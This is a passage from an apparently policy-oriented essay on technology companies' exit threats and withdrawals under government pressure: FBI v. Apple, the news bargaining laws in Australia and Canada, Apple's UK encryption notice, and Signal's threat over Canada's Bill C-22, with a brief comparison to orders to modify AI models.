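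The government relied on the All Writs Act, first passed in 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Its argument, reprinted in HackerNoon's *the all writs act and the san bernardino iphone case*, drew on a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* That decision upheld an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, and it allows courts to direct people who have done nothing wrong if they could frustrate a court's orders. Judges weigh how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden would be, and whether its help is necessary.

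### Apple's objections

Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). That is little work for one of the world's largest companies, so Apple's claim of an undue burden depended mainly on later uses of the software. In its March reply to the government, Apple (2016) said that adapting the finished software to another phone of the same model would take only minutes. It quoted the FBI's director, James Comey, who had told Congress that he would "of course" return to court with similar requests. Each use would increase the risk that someone stole the software.

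Apple also said its case differed from that of the telephone companies, which had used call-tracing equipment in their own business. In one case, their help took less than a minute. Apple had never built anything like the software the FBI wanted. Apple added that Congress had debated giving the government this power and decided against it.

Apple's other main argument was that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. Apple said that writing a program involves many expressive choices, and that by signing the file it would be endorsing code it considered dangerous. The U.S. government (2016) answered that requiring a company to add functional code to a commercial product affects speech only incidentally. The speech argument was probably Apple's weaker one. Courts had accepted that code can be speech, but Pym's order specified what the software must do and let Apple decide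 how to write it.

Apple also complained that the government had implied it would demand the company's source code and signing key if Apple refused. Levison had surrendered something similar. This demand would have required no programming, so it would have avoided Apple's objections about compelled speech and its engineers' time. It would also have been much more dangerous, because the government could have used the signing key to produce software that other iPhones would trust.

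Apple also took its case to the public. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote in an open letter that the company was challenging the FBI "with the deepest respect for American democracy and a love of our country" (reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*). In Hirschman's terms, this was voice without any prospect of exit. Apple could appeal to allies inside the state, including the defence secretary, Ashton Carter, who said he was not "a believer in backdoors".

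### The ruling in New York

On 29 February a federal magistrate judge in New York ruled for Apple in a separate case over a phone belonging to Jun Feng, a drug dealer who had already pleaded guilty. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple could unlock. Apple had helped with such phones at least 70 times, and it supplied the technical wording for the order in this case. It began to contest the government's authority only after the judge asked for its views. By mid-February about a dozen similar disputes were pending around the country.

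Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, held that the All Writs Act fills gaps in the law and cannot give the government a power that Congress has considered and not granted. He also found that all three factors from the telephone case favoured Apple. Apple had no part in Feng's crime. The government hadn't shown that it needed Apple's help, because two months before its application it had told another court that it had technology for bypassing iPhone passcodes. In assessing the burden on Apple, Orenstein considered both the financial cost and the company's choice about "the kind of corporation it aspires to be", and he saw no reason to doubt Apple's sincerity.

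The government argued that Apple enjoyed great legal and political benefits from being an American company, and so couldn't claim that helping American law enforcement would harm its reputation. Only a home government can make this argument. Orenstein rejected it because the same reasoning would condemn any citizen's dissent.

His decision didn't bind the court in California. The government appealed, but on 22 April it reported that someone had supplied Feng's passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. No appeals court ruled on the question.

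### The other way into the phone

Pym was due to hear the San Bernardino case on 22 March. The day before, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later they reported that it had worked, and the court withdrew its order. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

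The FBI had told the court that it needed Apple's help to open the phone. Two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) examined whether that was true. It found that Comey's testimony and the prosecutors' statements in court were accurate when they made them, because nobody at the FBI could open the phone at the time. But the FBI hadn't tried everything, because the unit responsible for extracting evidence from devices had asked other units and agencies what they already had without asking them to check with their outside suppliers.

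A second unit, which did hacking for national security cases, worked closely with a supplier that was almost 90% of the way to a solution. The unit's chief began contacting suppliers only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. The supplier came forward on 16 March. The FBI later said the supplier had finished the solution unprompted, which contradicted the chief's testimony.

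The chief of the first unit was unhappy that the case against Apple had collapsed, and asked his colleague why he had brought in the supplier. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, called the phone the "poster child" for the bureau's difficulties with encryption. She suspected that the first unit's chief had known of a solution and kept quiet, hoping for a favourable ruling. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had concealed an existing capability. EFF, a digital rights group, took the findings as support for its view that the FBI cared more about a precedent than about the phone. The findings do suggest that this was true of one unit chief, but the FBI's leaders seem to have believed what their technical staff told them.

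The dispute ended when the FBI found a substitute for Apple's help with that phone, whereas in China the existence of a substitute had hurt Google. Apple never had to write the software, and the government lost its chance to set a precedent. But the FBI still read the data, and Apple won no ruling that would protect it from similar demands later.

### An order to modify a model

The Apple order is the nearest precedent for an order to modify an AI model, because it would have required Apple's engineers to create a version of their product that Apple had decided not to make. An AI developer could similarly object that once it had trained a model to stop refusing certain requests, other agencies would want the same version and someone might steal it. A judge who followed Orenstein would also consider what kind of company the developer wanted to be.

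A legal basis would be harder to find for an army that wants to use a model in future operations. The All Writs Act helps carry out something a court has already ordered, such as a search, but the army has no warrant to enforce. It would need another source of authority, such as the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence.

The burden might also be quite different for an AI developer. Developers adjust their models all the time, so they would struggle to make Apple's argument that the government wanted something foreign to its business. Removing a separate filter or a written instruction to the model may take minutes, but if the model learned to refuse in training, the developer may have to retrain it, which is hard to specify in a court order. The FBI could have checked whether Apple's file disabled auto-erase, but it is harder to check whether retraining has removed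 one kind of refusal and left everything else intact. A developer that resented the order could do the job badly, as Levison did with his printout, and a judge would find it harder to tell.

Apple's defence by design is also less useful to AI developers. A phone maker can leave the encryption keys with its customers, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can always change it. Publishing the model wouldn't help, because the government could then modify it without the developer. A developer can leave some dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but it can't leave out the ability to read and summarise text, which is much of what a surveillance agency would want.

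Orenstein's hypothetical about a drug company may be a closer comparison for military use than the San Bernardino order. He asked the government whether a court could use the All Writs Act to make the company supply drugs for lethal injections if it objected to capital punishment. The government's lawyers called the question inflammatory, and later answered only that it would depend on the law and the facts. Like the drug company, an AI developer might have to keep supplying a product for killing, whereas the San Bernardino order required Apple to provide one file to search one phone.

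## News payment laws in Australia and Canada

Australia in 2021 and Canada in 2023 passed similar laws to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. Both companies threatened to withdraw services or news in each country, and Google eventually paid in both. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week and restored it after the government amended its bill. In August 2023 its parent company, Meta, blocked news in Canada, and the block is still in place.

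### What the laws required

Under Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, any platform the treasurer designated had to negotiate with every registered news business that asked. If the talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and a panel would choose one. This discourages extreme offers, because the panel would probably pick the other side's. A designated platform also could not predict its total bill, since it might face dozens of publishers, with a separate panel for each.

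Canada's Online News Act kept Australia's system of bargaining and final-offer arbitration but did not let a minister choose which platforms to cover. It applied to any search engine or social network above a certain size that made news available, including by linking to it. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, could exempt a platform that had already reached fair agreements with publishers. Under both laws, a platform that carried no news did not have to pay publishers.

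### Australia in 2021

On 22 January 2021 Google's managing director in Australia told a Senate committee that the company would have "no real choice" but to withdraw its search engine if the code became law as drafted. About 95% of searches in Australia went through Google, so Australians would have felt the loss immediately. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia didn't respond to threats.

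Google's threat to leave was hard to believe because it earned more than A$4 billion a year in Australia, many times what publishers could expect to win from it. Its best reason to leave was that other countries might follow Australia and demand payment for links. Microsoft then weakened the threat further. Its chief executive spoke to Morrison, and in early February the company publicly backed the code, said its search engine, Bing, would accept the same rules, and promised to invest in Bing. The search engine had less than 4% of the market and was probably worse for most users, but the government could now name a large supplier that wanted the business under the code.

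Google paid publishers to include their articles in a separate product, News Showcase, so it could still say that it didn't pay for links in search results. By 17 February it had agreed terms with Seven West Media and News Corp, two of the largest Australian publishers.

Facebook blocked news in Australia on 18 February, hours after the lower house passed the bill. Australians could no longer see or share news on Facebook, and people in other countries could not share Australian news. The block also emptied the pages of the weather bureau, state health departments, emergency services and charities, a few days before the country began vaccinating against Covid-19. Facebook said it had removed these pages by mistake because the bill defined news so broadly. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that former employees had accused the company of deliberately making the block too wide to pressure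 Parliament, an accusation Facebook denied.

On 23 February the government announced amendments and Facebook agreed to restore news. The amendments required the treasurer, before designating a platform, to consider what it had already contributed to Australian journalism through commercial deals and to give it a month's notice. They also required mediation before any arbitration. Parliament passed the amended bill two days later.

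The amendments kept the arbitration rules but made them easy for a company to avoid. Facebook signed deals with several large publishers, and the government designated neither Facebook nor Google. Rod Sims, who had led the competition regulator that designed the code, valued all the deals at more than A$200 million a year. Facebook's share was reportedly about A$70 million. The government could claim to have won because it got most of the money it wanted for publishers, and Facebook could because it avoided compulsory arbitration.

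### Canada in 2023

Facebook's week-long block on news in Australia didn't discourage the Canadian government. During the block, Steven Guilbeault, the minister responsible, condemned it and said Canada would press ahead with its own law. Meta warned in October 2022 that it might block news in Canada if the bill passed. Parliament passed the bill in June 2023, and on 1 August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

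The government had already suspended its advertising on both services in early July, after Meta said it would go ahead with the block. Later in August, wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Meta of putting profit ahead of people's safety. Meta didn't restore news. This time it hadn't blocked the pages of governments and emergency services, so it could say that official warnings were still reaching people.

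Google had also announced that it would remove links to Canadian news once the law took effect. This partial exit was more believable than its earlier threat to withdraw search from Australia. Draft regulations published in September 2023 used a formula that officials expected to cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million. In November Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, to a single body that would divide the money among publishers. The fixed amount was about 42% below the estimate, and Google avoided arbitration. The government made the change through regulations, so it didn't have to amend an act it had defended for more than a year.

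### What the block did to news in Canada

The most detailed measurements come from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto. It compared the social media activity of Canadian news outlets before and after the block and surveyed the public. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), its report on the first year, found that outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They gained little elsewhere, so their engagement across all social media fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had become inactive. The group estimated that Canadians saw news on Meta's services 11 million fewer times a day. Only 22% of survey respondents knew about the block.

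Engagement is an imperfect measure of what outlets lost, because it doesn't count readers who go directly to a newspaper's website. The study also had no comparison group of similar outlets that Meta hadn't blocked. But an 85% drop that begins with the block is too large to attribute to a general decline in interest. The block's effect on whether newsrooms survive is much less certain. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act and rejecting a break for Meta* (2026), a letter from a union that represents journalists, notes that 142 local outlets have closed in Canada in five years. Some of those closed before the block, and local papers had already been closing for years.

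Meta lost very little. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, found that the number of Canadians using Facebook each day and the time they spent there hardly changed in the first weeks of the block. The observatory's researchers also found that people in political Facebook groups stayed as active as before and shared screenshots and memes instead of links.

Some evidence suggests that what remained was less reliable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, calculated for Reuters that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% in the 90 days before the block to 6.9% in the 90 days after. Canadians may not have read more unreliable material, because the share would have risen by the same amount if engagement with unreliable sources had stayed the same and engagement with everything else had fallen by 70%.

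### Australia charges platforms that drop news

In 2024 Meta closed the news tab on Facebook in Australia and let its deals with publishers expire (Tobitt, 2026, *Australia to tax Meta if it doesn't pay news publishers*). Google renewed many of its deals, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* (2026). The treasurer could have designated Meta and forced it into arbitration. But Meta had by then blocked news in Canada for months and had told an Australian parliamentary committee that it hadn't ruled out doing the same in Australia. The government never designated it. Meta had made its threat believable in Australia by carrying it out in Canada, and it stopped paying Australian publishers without removing any links.

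The Australian government decided to replace the rule that Meta was exploiting. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) says the old code let platforms avoid their obligations by removing news. Parliament passed the new scheme on 20 August 2026. It charges large search and social media companies 2.5% of their Australian digital advertising revenue "whether or not they host a single news story", according to Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026). Reuters' *Australia Passes Law To Levy Tech Giants* (2026) also gives the rate as 2.5%, but Fahey's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* (2026) gives a final rate of 2.75%. The law took effect on 27 August and applies to companies with more than A$250 million of this revenue, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*.

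A platform can cancel the charge by signing deals with at least eight publishers. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar paid to a smaller one cancels A$2. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge. A platform that earns A$4 billion from Australian advertising, and so owes A$100 million, could cancel the whole charge by paying large publishers about A$67 million or smaller ones A$50 million.

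When a journalist asked what would happen if platforms walked away, the assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said they would pay more. In the Australian Government's transcript of the press conference, he estimates that the companies would pay A$200 million to A$250 million a year through deals, or A$350 million to A$400 million if they refused to make any. Dropping news used to let a platform avoid paying, but it now leads to the highest charge. Meta could escape the charge only by giving up most of its advertising business in Australia, so a threat to leave would be about as hard to believe as Google's was in 2021.

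Meta has turned to its home government for help. It argues that the charge breaches Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response, according to Constantin's *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax* (2026). Mulino said he was confident that the law met Australia's obligations. Google objects more to who has to pay. Tobitt quotes its complaint that the scheme excludes companies such as OpenAI although people now get their news in different ways. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) confirms that the law doesn't cover AI platforms, and ministers say they are dealing separately with what AI companies owe for news.

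### Canada considers an exemption

Canada's law is still in force, and Google's five-year arrangement runs until 2029. Some news still appears on Meta's services. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog, reports that Meta lets minor outlets post stories from the national news agency every day, and that a legal challenge had been waiting at the CRTC for 290 days.

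In November 2026 Politico reported that Meta and the Canadian government had been close to a deal before Canada broke off trade talks with the United States in August. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) summarises the reported terms. Meta would restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Online News Act. Politico's report relied on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss it. Legree's *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift* (2026) reports that in August the head of the publishers' association had seen no evidence that the government was abandoning the law.

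If the deal goes ahead on those terms, Meta will have won almost everything it wanted, since two salaries are trivial compared with C$62 million a year. But the block alone had not achieved this in three years. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, quotes Meta's policy director in Canada as saying the dispute would "very likely" be settled through the trade talks. Heer thought the director was telling the press this to put pressure on Ottawa, and noted that Canada had already dropped its tax on digital services the year before. The American government can threaten Canadian exporters, who have far more to lose than Canadian publishers.

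The government also needs Meta's money less. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that the government largely abandons the attempt to make platforms pay in its 2026 budget, and instead provides about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news. Miller has conceded that the news law and a similar law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

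### Why the results differed

News was worth little to Meta in both countries. The company said in 2021 that news made up less than 4% of what Australians saw in their feeds, and it later put the figure below 3% for Canada. Meta had an interest in reporting low figures, but the steady Canadian traffic supports them. Google depended more on news, because people use search engines to find out what has just happened, and some would switch to a competitor if Google stopped showing news. In the bargaining model, Meta would have lost almost nothing by leaving and Google would have lost a substantial amount, so Google had more reason to settle.

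That explains why Meta could keep blocking news in Canada, but not why it restored news in Australia. The Australian government had more to offer, because its bill was still before the Senate and a minister would decide which platforms to designate and could leave Facebook out. Canada had already passed its law, which applied automatically to any large platform that carried news. Canadian officials had seen that the Australian payments depended on private deals and ministerial discretion, and they wrote a stricter law that lacked the flexibility that had ended the Australian dispute.

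The Canadian government could still have used regulations to help Meta, as it did for Google. But Google wanted to pay a smaller, more predictable amount, while Meta didn't want to pay for links at all. Exempting Meta without payment would have given Google a strong reason to ask for the same, putting its C$100 million a year at risk. The government may also have expected Meta to give in, since Facebook had restored news in Australia within days. Meta had reasons to hold out longer in Canada, because other governments were considering similar laws and would have taken a Canadian payment as a precedent.

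Money is unusually easy to compromise over. Google and Canada could settle on any figure between zero and C$172 million, and when Meta paid nothing, the government could cover the shortfall from taxes. Critics of Canada's lawful access bill compare it with the news law, but a demand for access to private messages leaves much less room for compromise. A messaging company that agrees to open only a tenth of its users' conversations must still build the means to open the rest, and a government can't use its budget to replace access that only the company can provide.

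## Apple's withdrawal of encrypted backup from the United Kingdom

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to create a way to read data that customers had encrypted with keys Apple didn't hold. Apple responded by no longer offering that encryption to new users in the UK, but it kept selling them everything else. Britain seems to have since narrowed the order to British users rather than dropped it, although an American official announced in August 2025 that the demand had been dropped, and many people concluded that Apple had won. Most British users still can't use the encryption.

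### What Apple can read

The feature, called Advanced Data Protection, is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple keeps a copy of the keys to much of what a customer stores there, so it can help someone who has lost a phone recover their photos. It can also decrypt those photos when the police bring a warrant. Turning on Advanced Data Protection removes Apple's copy of the keys. Apple then can't help customers who lose access to their accounts, so they have to set up a recovery key or name a trusted contact before turning it on.

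Apple lists ten kinds of data that the setting covers and says fifteen others are end-to-end encrypted even when the setting is off. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) adds that Apple always holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars.

| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys by default | Who holds them with Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Device backups, iCloud Drive files, photos, notes, reminders, voice memos and four other kinds | Apple and the user | The user |
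| Saved passwords, health data and thirteen other kinds | The user | The user |
| Mail, contacts and calendars | Apple and the user | Apple and the user |

The backups probably matter most to investigators. Apple's iMessage service still has end-to-end encryption in the UK, but a phone's default backup includes the key to messages stored in iCloud. The police can therefore often use the backup to read messages that Apple couldn't have decrypted in transit. They need only one person's backup to read a conversation, so an American who uses Advanced Data Protection still loses some privacy when writing to a friend in Manchester who can't use it.

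### How a technical capability notice works

Apple received a technical capability notice, which the Home Secretary can issue under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A notice requires a company to build and keep the means to carry out any later warrants, but doesn't itself authorise surveillance. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied.

Bernard Keenan, who teaches law at University College London, sets out the procedure in Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’*. The Home Secretary must consult the company and decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve that decision. The company can ask for a review, which involves a technical board with members from industry and the intelligence services. It can then appeal to the Investigatory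 Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

*The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri 2026) explains that section 255(8) of the act forbids a company to reveal the existence or contents of a notice without the Home Secretary's permission. The government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that any notice exists. This secrecy makes an exit threat hard to use, because a company can't publicly threaten to leave over an order it isn't allowed to mention. Apple's public statement gives no reason for withdrawing the feature.

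Secrecy also hides which companies comply. Computer Weekly reports that telephone companies such as BT have quietly complied with similar notices, and that Apple is believed to be the first technology company to challenge one. In March 2025, Apple and Google told American lawmakers that they couldn't say whether they had received a notice.

According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice also covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world and required Apple to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable". The authorities would still have needed a warrant to see anyone's data, and Computer Weekly interprets the documents to mean that the notice didn't permit bulk surveillance. The documents are good evidence of the notice's terms but not proof, because the tribunal was using "assumed facts",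 which let judges hear legal arguments in public without establishing what the government did.

### From the notice to the dismissed claim

Apple had said well before the notice that it would withdraw services from the UK rather than make them less secure, but the Home Office issued it anyway. On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed the notice and predicted that Apple would stop offering the feature in Britain, which Apple did two weeks later.

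Apple also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Government lawyers wanted the case kept so secret that the hearing wouldn't appear on the tribunal's public list. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges wrote that a hearing on those terms would have been "a truly extraordinary step". On 7 April they allowed the public to know that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue these notices.

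By then the American government was involved. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Andy Biggs, on 25 February that a back door into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. She had learned of the matter from the press. President Trump met the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, two days later, and afterwards told *The Spectator*, "We told them you can't do this." Wyden and Biggs had suggested that the US reconsider sharing intelligence with Britain if Apple had to comply, according to CyberScoop's *UK abandons Apple backdoor demand after US diplomatic pressure*.

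In July a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". In August Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its mandate for a back door into "the protected encrypted data of American citizens", but the British government did not confirm this.

In September the Home Office issued a new notice, which the *Financial Times* reported on 1 October. It applied only to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that nobody outside the dispute knows whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. On 6 October the tribunal, with the agreement of both sides, dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances". It did not decide whether the original notice was lawful.

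Apple confirmed in October that it still couldn't offer encrypted backup in the UK. The belief that it won comes largely from the August announcement, but Gabbard had spoken only of Americans. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* called the reversal "a meaningful precedent for Fourth Amendment protections", referring to the American constitutional limit on searches. The reversal was a diplomatic concession rather than a legal precedent, and courts had ruled only on secrecy.

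### The claims in 2026

Privacy International and Liberty, two British campaign groups, had brought their own claim with two individuals in March 2025, and it continued after Apple's was dismissed. The tribunal first planned to hear it in early 2026 and later moved the hearing to December 2026. Apple then filed a second claim in July, and both sides now expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

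The government kept refusing to say whether there was a notice. In February 2026 the UK's information regulator accepted that refusal in its decision on a freedom of information request, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026). On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) did not accept it, and confirmed that the Home Secretary has given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri say no court had publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes before.

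The judges were unsympathetic to the argument that confirmation would harm national security. Newspapers had cited government sources, and the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Office also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any damage.

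The ruling left the notice in force and its contents secret. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second ground, it could probably restore encrypted backup in the UK, but as a result of its legal challenge rather than its withdrawal of the feature.

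For now, people in the UK who hadn't turned on encrypted backup by February 2025 can't do so. Those who had can still use it. Apple can't switch it off remotely and has said these users will have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, but by late November 2026 it had set no deadline. Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, wonders whether Apple will lock anyone out or quietly never enforce the rule.

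### The arguments over access

The Home Office argues that a judge can already authorise the police to search a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online storage should be no different. In its fullest public statement, which appears in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the department says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It says decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Keenan, who opposes the notice, expected the government also to argue that default protection is good enough for nearly everyone. Apple leaves Advanced Data Protection off unless a customer chooses it, which supports that point.

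Apple answers that data breaches are increasing, and that it has never built a back door or master key and never will. If it could open protected accounts for British police, a hacker who stole the method could open them too, and other governments would ask for the same access. Wyden and Biggs added that Apple doesn't make different encryption software for different countries, so a weakness built for Britain would affect Americans too.

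The government's claim that it only wants Apple to "maintain" an ability is fair for ordinary accounts. But Apple has never been able to read data protected by Advanced Data Protection, so the notice demands something new for accounts that use it. Apple's security argument is also stronger against a hidden back door than against the loss of the feature. With default accounts, someone could steal or misuse Apple's keys, but users can at least find out that Apple holds them. A secret back door would deceive the people who had taken the most care, including journalists and lawyers with sources and clients to protect.

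Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the police need this access. A June 2025 article listed in Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* argued that the police have brought successful prosecutions without such notices. But successful prosecutions reveal little about the cases investigators had to abandon, and the government has not published how many there were.

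### What the withdrawal gave the government

By withdrawing the feature, Apple did much of what the Home Office wanted. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys to a British customer's backups, photos and files, so the police can get them with a warrant. Martin writes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied", though without building a back door.

The government's access is incomplete. British users who turned the feature on in time keep it, the fifteen other kinds of data stay out of reach, and a careful criminal can store backups on a computer at home. The gain may have been modest at first, if most customers had never used the feature. The withdrawal would become more valuable to the government over time, because it stops future customers from putting their backups beyond the reach of a warrant. That may be why the Home Office issued a new notice in September 2025, seven months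 after Apple had withdrawn the feature, since without one Apple could have restored it at any time.

Nearly all the harm fell on British customers. They lost a protection against hackers and dishonest insiders as well as the police, and foreign courts with jurisdiction over Apple can now obtain their data too. Apple never charged for the feature, so it gave up no direct revenue, and it kept its British sales of phones and storage. Google, by contrast, gave up a business when it closed its Chinese search engine. The withdrawal mainly hurt Apple's reputation for privacy, and the company limited that damage by publicly expressing regret.

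Apple had little to lose by withdrawing encrypted backup, so the government had good reason to believe the threat. But the threat gave Apple no leverage, because customers would fall back on Apple's default backup service, whose contents a warrant could reach. The same could happen to an AI developer that offers a mode in which it keeps no record of customers' conversations. If a government demanded access to those conversations and the developer withdrew the mode, future conversations would be stored where a warrant could reach them. By contrast, if a developer refused to supply a model for surveillance and withdrew it from the agency concerned, the agency would gain nothing from the withdrawal.

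### Why the worldwide demand was narrowed

The withdrawal can't have been what protected users abroad. Apple removed the feature only in the UK, so the demand for everyone else's data remained in place, as the *Washington Post* had predicted. To satisfy that part of the notice in the same way, Apple would have had to withdraw the feature worldwide.

The lawsuit probably helped get the notice narrowed. It kept the dispute in the news, and by the summer of 2025 the government faced a hearing on its claim to power over people in other countries. A narrower notice was easier to defend. Keenan suggested in October that Apple may have dropped the lawsuit because it didn't expect to beat an order limited to British users. Apple sued again in 2026, which suggests that it has become more hopeful of winning or that something in the dispute has changed.

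American pressure is the explanation with the best evidence. The official who predicted in July that the Home Office would back down said the American vice-president was "very annoyed", and didn't mention the tribunal. Gabbard had an interest in taking credit, but British officials had given the same account a month before her announcement. The US could also apply pressure that no company could. An agreement in force since 2022 lets British investigators request data directly from American companies, and JURIST notes that it bars each country from targeting the other's citizens. Britain would have lost a great deal if the US had suspended that agreement or shared less intelligence.

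An example with invented numbers shows why US pressure would narrow the demand without ending it. Suppose the Home Office values access at 10, 7 for users in Britain and 3 for everyone else. Apple's withdrawal gives the government 6 of the 7 but weakens the country's security, a loss of 1, so the government is 5 better off than if it had dropped the demand. Now suppose the US will impose a loss of 4 for as long as the notice covers Americans. The foreign data is worth only 3, so the government gives it up and keeps the rest.

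Apple wanted to sell the same security everywhere, but the US government mainly wanted to protect Americans, and it stopped helping Apple once it had done so. When Vice-President JD Vance complained to Starmer in February 2025 about British limits on free speech, he said that what the British did in their own country was "up to them", but objected to the effects on American companies and citizens. After the September notice, two senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind the order. The US government does not oppose access to encrypted data in principle, since the FBI tried in 2016 to make Apple help it open a locked iPhone.

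Apple also got this help partly by luck. British law barred it from telling the US government about the notice, and Gabbard learned of it only because someone leaked it to a newspaper. The Home Office has since allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff. According to a September 2026 letter to the tribunal from Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson, Apple also asked to discuss the matter with Congress, but the British government refused.

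## Signal and other services that threaten to leave entirely

Apple withdrew one feature from Britain and kept selling phones there. Signal has no comparable feature to give up, because its only product is a free messaging app designed so that Signal can't read the messages and keeps almost no record of who sent them. When a government demands access, Signal threatens to leave altogether. It has made this threat in Britain, Sweden and the European Union, and in 2026 in Canada, where several sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs) made similar threats over the same bill.

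### What Bill C-22 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-22 in March 2026. The companies object mainly to its second part. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a persistent critic of the bill, explains in *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* that this part creates two kinds of obligation. Companies would have to build and maintain the technical means for police and the intelligence service to extract information they are authorised to see. They would also have to keep metadata, which can include locations, for up to a year on all their users, including those nobody suspects of anything, though investigators would still need legal authority to obtain it.

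Cabinet would name the "core providers" that have to meet these obligations, probably large telephone and satellite companies. But the public safety minister could impose the same obligations by order on almost any business that handles information electronically for people in Canada. According to Geist (2026), officials have said that the law could reach AI services. The minister's order would need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, a watchdog for the security agencies, but not a judge's warrant. A company that received an order couldn't reveal it.

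A provider could refuse any obligation that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its service. The government relied on this exception when it said the companies had misread the bill. National Post's *After 'misunderstanding,' federal officials are open to changes* quotes Shannon Hiegel, a senior Public Safety official, as saying that police couldn't make Signal redesign its app so that messages could be decrypted. Signal would hand over encrypted data, and the police would have to crack it or work from related information such as metadata. The journalist Justin Ling, quoted in *Bill C–22 Can Be Corrected*, agreed that the bill didn't force companies to introduce back doors.

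Hiegel's assurance covered the content of messages but not metadata, which Signal has chosen not to collect. The exception was also vague. It originally applied to a "substantial risk" that someone without authority could access secure information, and Geist objected that the bill didn't explain what that meant.

### Who threatened what

Signal's vice-president for strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security on 2 June that if Signal had to choose between betraying its users and leaving a market, "we will leave" (*Evidence*, 2026). He feared that an order could force Signal to add a hidden account to a private group, so that an investigator received every message without the other members knowing. Asked whether Signal would leave only over a demand for messages, he said that compulsory metadata retention or a forced redesign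 would each be enough.

The VPN companies were less definite or threatened a smaller withdrawal. Windscribe, based in Toronto, said it would move its headquarters abroad. NordVPN said it would consider "all viable options", including removing its presence from Canada. DuckDuckGo, which also makes a search engine and a browser, confirmed to Global News that it would remove its VPN from Canada if the bill passed as it then stood. The head of Tailscale, another Toronto company, didn't threaten to leave but said the company might have to serve European customers without Canadian staff or servers.

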